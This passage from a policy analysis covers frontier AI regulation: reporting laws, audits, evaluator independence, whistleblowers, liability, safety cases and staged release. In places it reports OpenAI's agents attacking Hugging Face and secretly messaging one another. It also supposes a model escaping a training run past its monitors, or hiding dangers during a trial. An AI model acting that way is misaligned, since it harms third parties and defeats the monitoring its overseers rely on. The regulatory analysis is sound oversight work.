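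*Both eyes open* found that bounties for catching violators discourage private regulators from investing in good detection. It proposes that the government instead pay every private regulator and take the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. In the paper's main example, good detection costs a regulator 1 and the payment is 1.2. AI companies behave safely if they see that their regulator has good detection, and unsafely if it does not. A regulator with good detection therefore keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after costs, while one without it loses the payment and earns nothing.

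This system works only if the government finds out what private regulators miss. The example assumes that it always does. If the government discovered only one failure in five, a bad regulator would keep the payment 80% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 5, not 1, to make good detection worthwhile. The government could instead pay less and fine regulators for the failures it discovers. Either way, it would need its own inspectors who could recognise poor safety work.

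## What reporting laws ask developers to count, describe and have audited

An inspector needs a legal duty to judge a developer's work against. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had laws aimed at the most advanced AI models, and a federal bill was before Congress. In all of them, a few numbers, mainly training compute and company revenue, determine which companies are covered. Most of the safety duties require those companies to describe a practice in their own words, and only some of the laws require anyone else to test the description.

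### Figures and descriptions in the AI Act

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. It must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. An official can use the first two figures to repeat the calculation from the invented training run and check the reported compute. The annex doesn't list the number of chips, which is needed for the hardware method, but the Commission can ask for it under Article 91.

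In the rest of the documentation, the developer describes its main design choices, where the training data came from and how it tested the model. For models above the threshold, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An official can confirm that an evaluation took place. But "adequate" and "state of the art" have no unit of measurement, so the developer and the Commission can read the same test log and disagree about whether it satisfies the law.

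The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties. They must write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and what they will do at each. Before releasing a model, they must send the AI Office a report on which risks they examined, how they tested for them and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by an American think tank, notes that the Act itself does not mandate outside evaluation. The requirement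 therefore applies only to developers that sign the Code.

The Commission's own powers go further than the Code. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model when a developer's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its other duties. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. None of the American laws gives an authority comparable powers to test whether safety work was good enough.

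The Commission has started with the easiest item, the training-data summaries that more than 30 companies had failed to publish. Such a case would be easy to defend in court and lets a new agency practise its procedures, but regulators learn almost nothing about safety from it.

### What the American states require

The main compute threshold in the American laws dates from October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

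California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so the hypothetical run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger the EU's heavier duties but none of California's. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments in a report published with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Internal use is the component that outsiders find hardest to check.

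According to CSIS, Californian legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire an outside evaluator to test these descriptions, but removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required an outside audit, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. The final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because it has its own staff, that office could inspect developers more regularly than California's attorney general, who also has to enforce every other state law.

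Illinois went further with SB 315, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the law, so the largest developers seem to find such audits tolerable.

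The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A $1 million fine can't deter a violation worth $10 million to the developer, even if the state catches every violation. However, a prosecutor might be able to prove many violations at once, and bad publicity may hurt a developer more than the fine.

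Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, dealt with auditors. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that met safety standards, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a channel for complaints about them, and barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had recently audited. Neither version would have required frontier developers to be audited. A regulator could still use voluntary certificates to choose whom to inspect, starting with developers that have none, because a developer that expects to fail has a reason not to apply.

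### Publishing a framework and following it

All nine sets of rules that CSIS compared include a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes, often with redactions. The law lists the subjects, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and protects the model from theft, and the developer decides what it will do about each. Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law.

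Under this approach, regulators check whether a developer did what it had promised, which they can often settle from dated records. They don't have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, a harder question on which competent people disagree. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still required that judgement, because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text omits this prohibition.

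Suppose one developer promises that five specialists will spend at least three weeks trying to get help with biological weapons from each new model, and that it won't release the model if they succeed. Another promises to "conduct appropriate testing and take the results into account". If the first developer's specialists finish two days early, an auditor can prove a violation from their timesheets. If the second developer tests for only an afternoon, an auditor would struggle to prove a violation. In the audit model, the detection rate is close to 100% for the first promise and close to zero for the second, even though the first developer did far more work.

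Honest mistakes make this worse. If a developer has made 40 specific promises and has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year, it has a 55% chance of breaking at least one. With five such promises, the chance is 10%. A lawyer would tell the developer with 40 promises to delete most of them. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

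There are still good arguments for this approach. Nobody knows which tests will be appropriate in two years, and a statute that named them would soon be out of date. Developers already had frameworks of this kind, so the laws could take effect quickly. For the same reason, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critical reading of an OpenAI policy proposal, calls transparency requirements the part of that proposal most ready to implement. Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, and a vague one looks poor beside a specific one. Heavier alternatives have mostly failed politically. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors.

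A regulator can discourage vague promises without deciding what is safe. It can prescribe the form of the promises, for example by requiring every framework to state how many days of testing each danger will get, who will do it and which result would stop a release. The developer would still choose the numbers, but it would have to give them. Khan wants a defined list of fields, a schedule and an official who settles disputes about what a developer may withhold. The regulator should also treat a missed deadline differently from a skipped test, since a developer that expects the same penalty for both will promise as little as possible.

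Like any measurable requirement, a prescribed form may lead developers to shift effort towards the items on it, but that seems a smaller danger than a framework nobody can violate.

### What an audit should cover

The disagreement over audits is partly about what the auditor should check. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal that Khan analysed, would have large developers hire an independent party each year to audit whether they had implemented their framework, internal controls and governance. Khan objects that the developer would write the framework, write the report about it and decide what to remove from the public version. An audit of compliance would not show whether the report was complete or the removals were justified. Khan proposes that the developer file a confidential, unredacted version with the regulator, which would take little effort and help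 any inspector.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have outsiders answer both questions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so doing more of the training in those later stages would not exempt a model. A developer's duties depend on its size. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

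According to BillTrack50, another tracking site, large developers would publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of their compliance with it. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body. This organisation would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A vague framework would not protect the developer at this stage, because the verifier could find it inadequate even if the developer followed it perfectly.

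The drawback is that the verifier has to answer the hard question without a standard, which the bill cannot provide. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, so missed violations and false alarms would both be more common than in a compliance audit. A company's tier also depends on how it classifies its spending, which matters mainly for companies close to a threshold.

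Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, considers the lack of a standard an advantage. The bill would let several verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of fixing one testing method in law, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. But revocation works only if the government learns of failures, and the first one it sees may be catastrophic. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

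There may be too few qualified verifiers. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece that favours national rules, warns that a shortage of assessors could delay new companies as effectively as a ban. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year. Khan doubts that a private market is worth building for roughly five frontier developers, and thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent. Representative Josh Gottheimer also prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models. With so few companies, the case for a public inspectorate is strong if Congress funds it. The American testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for two of the safety inspections in the invented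 budget.

OpenAI's proposal also includes a government evaluation, but a weaker one. The American centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for release decisions, and that the centre should take on new tasks only as it gains the means to perform them. Under such a rule, however, Congress would effectively end the inspections if it underfunded the centre. Anthropic proposed a different system in June 2026, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI has since moved closer to compulsory outside review, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports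 that one of the company's top executives has endorsed such review.

The FRONTIER Act's penalties would be much larger than those of the states. It would fine developers up to $1 million per day for each violation of its reporting duties, so a developer that left one uncorrected for 100 days could owe $100 million. That is roughly the fine in the basic audit example, where inspecting one report in ten was enough. Unlike a fixed maximum, a daily fine also grows the longer a developer profits from the violation.

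The bill may change before Congress votes on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. After the midterm elections gave the Democrats both chambers, Trahan began to rework the bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released a full text by the end of November. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before the next one convenes on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors have to reintroduce it.

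Whether the Illinois audits survive depends on a clause in the bill that, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December that differing state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states need to be able to respond to new risks. For audits, common standards matter more than which government sets them. If one audit could satisfy several authorities, as OpenAI proposes, the few qualified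 auditors would repeat less of each other's work and have more time for inspection.

### The regimes side by side

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and one page long. Trump called it "morally binding". According to AP, it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. It doesn't explain how the outside reviews should work.

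| Regime and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Items counted | Items described | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Compute, parameters, data, training time, energy | Evaluations, risk reduction, security; under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
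| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute and revenue, to decide who is covered | Framework, report on each new model, risks of internal use | Attorney general; outside audit optional | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Framework and reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services; outside audit optional | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
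| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compute and company size | Compute and company size | Framework and reports | Independent auditor every year | Civil penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, bills in their 2025 versions | Developer applies for a certificate; auditor offers audits | None | Safety practices, for the certificate | Private certifiers; state register of auditors | Loss of the certificate under SB 813 |
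| FRONTIER Act, bill in Congress | 10^26 operations, then revenue and AI spending | Compute, revenue, AI spending | Framework and report on each new model | Annual auditor; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord, voluntary | Signature | None | Internal controls | External auditor or evaluator | None |

The laws require developers to count few things, and only the EU's requires figures that an inspector could check against one another. The American laws use numbers almost entirely to decide which companies are covered, so a more accurate count makes no difference once a developer admits that it is above the thresholds. An American regulator with a few inspectors therefore has little reason to audit the compute figures of well-known developers, and should spend its time on the descriptions.

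### Who decides what an auditor may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and report freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said both were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

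Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it said, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it removed anything major. But a contract that Reuters saw, of a kind AI companies already use with some evaluators, can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. What the evaluator can publish under such a contract depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

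An evaluator with an employee's access may learn how a company trains its models and could take that knowledge to a competitor. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would also help criminals. Technology companies routinely put clauses to protect such information in contracts with outside firms. But a person with experience of past evaluations told Reuters that the information a company most wants to keep secret can be the same information that readers need to judge a model's risk.

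Two of the precautions under discussion would make inspections worse. Having company staff observe the evaluators at work would discourage employees from speaking openly in interviews. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would shrink the already small supply of evaluators. It would also keep them from comparing how different developers do the same work, which is one of the few ways to recognise poor safety work where no standard exists. A waiting period before an evaluator moves to a competitor would protect secrets with less harm to inspections, though it would not remove the shortage.

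Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent of a company that controls the evaluator's access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* distinguishes between protecting technical details and sparing a company embarrassment. It proposes that companies be allowed to correct errors and identify dangerous information, while an independent security expert decides what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any removals and any serious disagreement.

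That proposal is better than leaving the decision on removals to either side, because an independent decision would give sceptics of each side less to object to. The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows why this might matter, since readers had only the investigators' word and OpenAI's that the removals were harmless. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

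Control over publication can be as damaging as a poor inspection. Suppose auditors recognise 30% of cases of neglected safety work, and the developer can keep a third of their findings from the regulator. The effective detection rate falls to 20%, and the inspection rate needed in the earlier example rises from 33% to 50%. A regulator with its own right to the full report avoids this loss, regardless of what is published. The Commission can demand such a report. SB 53 at least requires developers to keep unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted material. The White House accord gives no authority a right to any information, so people outside the company will learn only what the evaluator may publish.

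Funding and access are also unsettled. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay evaluators and how they can survive as organisations. The article also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, even an evaluator with a perfect contract could find nobody inside the company willing to explain what the records leave out.

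## What can back a statement that no inspector can confirm

Even a regulator with excellent auditors will receive statements that nobody outside the company can confirm, such as a developer's claim that its safety testing was adequate or that it took its employees' concerns seriously before a release. The weight such a statement deserves depends on whether the developer could have proved it and what the developer would lose if it were false.

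### Why silence about a provable fact is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will usually do so even if no law requires it, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. The same reasoning applies to a compute figure. Suppose five developers have trained models with 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 × 10^24 FLOP. Each wants the regulator to think its figure is low and could prove the true figure with cloud records. If all five stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average of 10 × 10^24 for each, so the developers at 2 and 6 would show their records. The other three average 14, so the developer at 10 would now gain by disclosing, and then so would the developer at 14. The developer at 18 would gain nothing by disclosing, but the regulator could infer its figure because it would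 be the only one still silent.

This works only if the regulator knows the evidence exists. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having lost its records, and the regulator can't tell lost records from hidden ones. The developers at 14 and 18 can then stay silent even if they have their records, because the regulator would assume a figure of only about 11.7 for a silent developer. A legal duty to keep records removes the excuse of having lost them.

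A contract can also let readers learn from a company's refusal to confirm a statement. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Apollo Research and three other organisations to evaluate its work from inside. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest, and to explain how this limits its conclusions.

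### Why a claim of adequate testing says little

No record can prove that testing was adequate, so a developer that says nothing about it may only lack proof, and one that claims its testing was adequate may be saying what any developer would say. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed statements that take no effort to make and cannot be proved, and found that they convey information only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

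Suppose the quality of a developer's testing lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to trust the developer exactly as much as its testing deserves, while the developer wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed exact figures, every developer would add 10 points. The developer can credibly convey at most whether the quality is above or below 30. The regulator then sets its trust at 65 or 15, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 30 would like a trust level of 40, which is equally far from both, so no developer gains by making the false statement. If the developer wanted 25 or more points of undeserved trust, the regulator could learn nothing from its statements.

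In this example the regulator learns more from an admission than from a reassurance, because "below 30" covers a much narrower range than "above 30". A regulator should likewise give more weight to a developer's report that its model has a dangerous ability than to a report that it found none. A developer that always wants as little scrutiny as possible will call its testing adequate whether or not it was. The claim becomes informative only if something makes it harder or riskier for a careless developer to make than for a careful one.

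### Penalties for false statements

A fine for lying imposes such a cost if the truth may come out later. If the developer gains €10 million from a false statement and the fine is €100 million, a 10% chance that the lie is eventually proven is enough to deter it. Delay weakens the deterrent. If proof would take five years to emerge and the developer discounts the future by 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to only €62 million today, and the required chance of proof rises to 16%.

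The AI Act penalises incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. American federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about a material fact, even in a voluntary statement. That law could give some weight to what developers tell the American testing centre, which can't compel them to say anything.

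These penalties work much better for facts, such as how long a test lasted, than for judgements. If a developer says its testing was adequate, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer didn't believe this or had no reasonable basis for it.

Internal messages can sometimes prove that a company knew its statement was false. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If a company in that position had told a regulator that its monitoring was adequate, such emails would be strong evidence that it knew otherwise. But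 a regulator has to learn that the emails exist before it can ask for them.

### Employees who report violations

Employees often know what an inspector can't see. If ten employees know about a violation and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the regulator has a 40% chance of hearing about it. With 50 such employees, the chance is 92%. These figures assume that the employees decide independently, which they rarely do. For example, if the company fires one person for reporting a violation, the others may all become less willing to report.

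SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act. If an employer dismisses someone who reported a violation, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds.

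The dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October shows why the burden of proof matters, because outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. It stands by the decision and says its investigation found a breach beyond what they described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to responsible people within the company, but its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Legislators could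 add evaluators whom the regulator has approved.

A reward gives an employee a reason to speak, which protection alone doesn't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers a reward. At the same rates, a €100 million fine would earn an employee €10 million to €30 million, which might compensate for a lost career. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would earn them at most $300,000, which probably wouldn't. Rewards also attract weak or dishonest reports, and the regulator needs staff to sort through them. Even with a reward, an employee would find it much easier to prove that a test didn't take place than that it was done poorly.

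### Testing a claim after an incident

An accident can expose weak safety work that no inspector noticed. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. An investigator can then compare the incident with the developer's earlier claims, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found that OpenAI's supposedly separate agents had been exchanging messages.

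What developers must report depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would count only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A reporting duty that starts on discovery also favours developers that don't look for incidents. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their models and by penalising them for incidents they should have noticed.

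Records make an investigation possible, and they are most useful if the developer can't change them afterwards. But an investigation starts only after an incident, so a claim may go untested for years. A developer with no incidents may have done good work or may have been lucky. Even three years without an incident are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual probability of an incident as high as 63%. Near misses are more common than disasters, so requiring developers to report them would provide more evidence. For a catastrophe that could kill many people, however, an investigation afterwards is too late.

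### When the developer pays for the harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to work carefully even if nobody inspects its work. Suppose better safety work costs €30 million a year and reduces the annual probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do €10 billion of harm and the developer had to pay for all of it, the work would save the developer €100 million a year on average. But a developer with assets of €2 billion can't lose more than that, so the work would save it only €20 million a year, and it won't spend €30 million to do so.

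The effect of liability also depends on what the developer believes about its risk. If it thinks its accident risk is a tenth of the true figure, it expects to save only €10 million, however large its assets. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, prove that making developers pay for the harm they cause leads to the best decisions when they and society agree about the risks and they can pay in full. The result fails if damages can exceed what developers are able to pay, or if developers are more optimistic than society and so underestimate what they will have to pay.

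Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, since an insurer with deep reserves would charge according to its own estimate of the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies for companies. An insurer would also have to judge the developer's safety work to set a fair price, so it would need its own inspectors.

Victims also have to connect the harm to a particular model and company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes this somewhat easier. It covers software, and a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so hiding safety records no longer helps the company. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an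 AI agent attacked would have to rely on other laws.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly calls it a structured and defensible argument, and traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. Normally, a regulator that wants to stop a developer has to show that something is wrong, but with a safety case the developer has to show that the system is safe enough. If the developer can't support an essential step of the argument, the case fails, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

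For example, a developer might argue in a safety case that a model in training can't attack other companies' computers because it has no internet connection, monitors would notice an escape attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. If the developer had never tested the monitors, a regulator who had to prove that the model was dangerous couldn't do so, but one who received this safety case could reject it. The developer would then have a reason to produce evidence, just as developers with provable compute figures do.

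The strength of an argument also depends on how its steps combine. Suppose an argument has three independent steps, each 95% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all three, it is about 86% likely to hold. If any one is enough, the chance that all three fail is about one in 8,000. But safeguards often fail together, for instance when one software flaw both connects a model to the internet and switches off its monitor, so a reviewer has to check whether the steps are really independent.

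OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea well before release. It says developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

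卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. Auditors are to have enough access to check whether the argument is sound. The written dissent may be the most useful of these measures for an outside inspector, who could start from the objections of someone who knows the system well.

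By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a further proposal to require all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

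OpenAI's own executives still decide whether its safety cases meet the burden of proof. If the law required safety cases, a regulator would decide instead, but it would need staff who could recognise a weak argument. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Safety cases require the developer to gather the evidence, but someone independent still has to read them sceptically.

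### Releasing a model in two stages

A regulator can avoid some of these judgements by limiting how many people use a new model until there is more evidence about it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a rule can work even if the regulator does not know what the developer privately believes about the risk.

One option is to tax the expected harm at a rate that corrects for the developer's optimism. Optimistic developers would pay more than pessimistic ones, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A regulator that knows only the range of possible beliefs can set a single tax rate, but this leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

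A limit on the number of users works better. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or permits a trial with a limited number of people. In the second, it uses the trial results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the model. Suppose knowing the true risk would be worth €100 million to society, and each trial user adds €100 of expected net harm. A trial with one million people would certainly reveal the risk, and the chance of learning it from a smaller trial rises with the square root of the number of users. The regulator should then allow 250,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of an answer. A developer that thought each user added only €50 of harm would prefer a trial with a million. Under the limit, it uses all 250,000 places, as would any developer more optimistic than the regulator. The regulator can therefore set the limit using its own estimate of the risk,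 without knowing the developer's.

This rule suits a regulator with few inspectors, because it can count users much more easily than it can judge safety work. Developers already release some models this way. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone sees the outcome of the trial. In practice the developer holds most of the data, so the regulator would need its own access to incident reports and usage logs. The second is that the regulator can reverse the release. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and withdrawing the model achieves little. In that case, the paper's rule allows the release only if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm. A trial could also miss a danger that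 appears only with millions of users, or one that a model conceals while few people are using it.

### Choosing between an audit and liability

Developers may know more about their own risks than they will say, but a regulator can sometimes infer those risks from the choices developers make. The economist Roland Fryer argued in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026 that regulators should offer companies a menu of rules instead of requiring the same paperwork from all of them. A summary by the blogger aritang illustrates this with two tracks. On one, a company gives a certified auditor full access and has lighter duties otherwise. On the other, it keeps its secrets but must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was negligent. Safe companies would be expected to choose the audit and risky ones liability, so the regulator could tell them apart by their choices.

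Suppose an accident would do €1 billion of harm, and the chance of one is 1% at a safe developer and 10% at a risky one. The audit costs a developer €5 million, and failing it costs another €300 million. The table gives each developer's expected cost in millions of euros.

| | Safe developer: audit / liability | Risky developer: audit / liability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit detects 50% of risky developers, no false alarms | 5 / 10 | 155 / 100 | They choose different tracks |
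| Audit detects only 20% | 5 / 10 | 65 / 100 | Both choose the audit |
| Audit detects 50%, with 5% false alarms | 20 / 10 | 155 / 100 | Both choose liability |
| As in the top row, but each can pay at most €300 million for an accident | 5 / 3 | 155 / 30 | Both choose liability |

The menu works only if auditors can tell safe developers from risky ones and developers can pay for the harm they cause, the two conditions most in doubt for advanced AI. According to the summary, some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, don't know how risky they are, and the problem gets harder if companies can also change their behaviour unobserved. A menu could still make some inspections unnecessary, but auditors would need to be able to recognise poor safety work.

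### Licences that work like a bet

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that a developer back its claim with money. The developer pays a fee for a licence, and the results of later tests determine how much it may earn. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer that breaks the rule can't expect to recover its fee, while one that complies can expect to make a profit. Developers that know they don't comply would then stay out of the market without an inspector having to prove anything against them.

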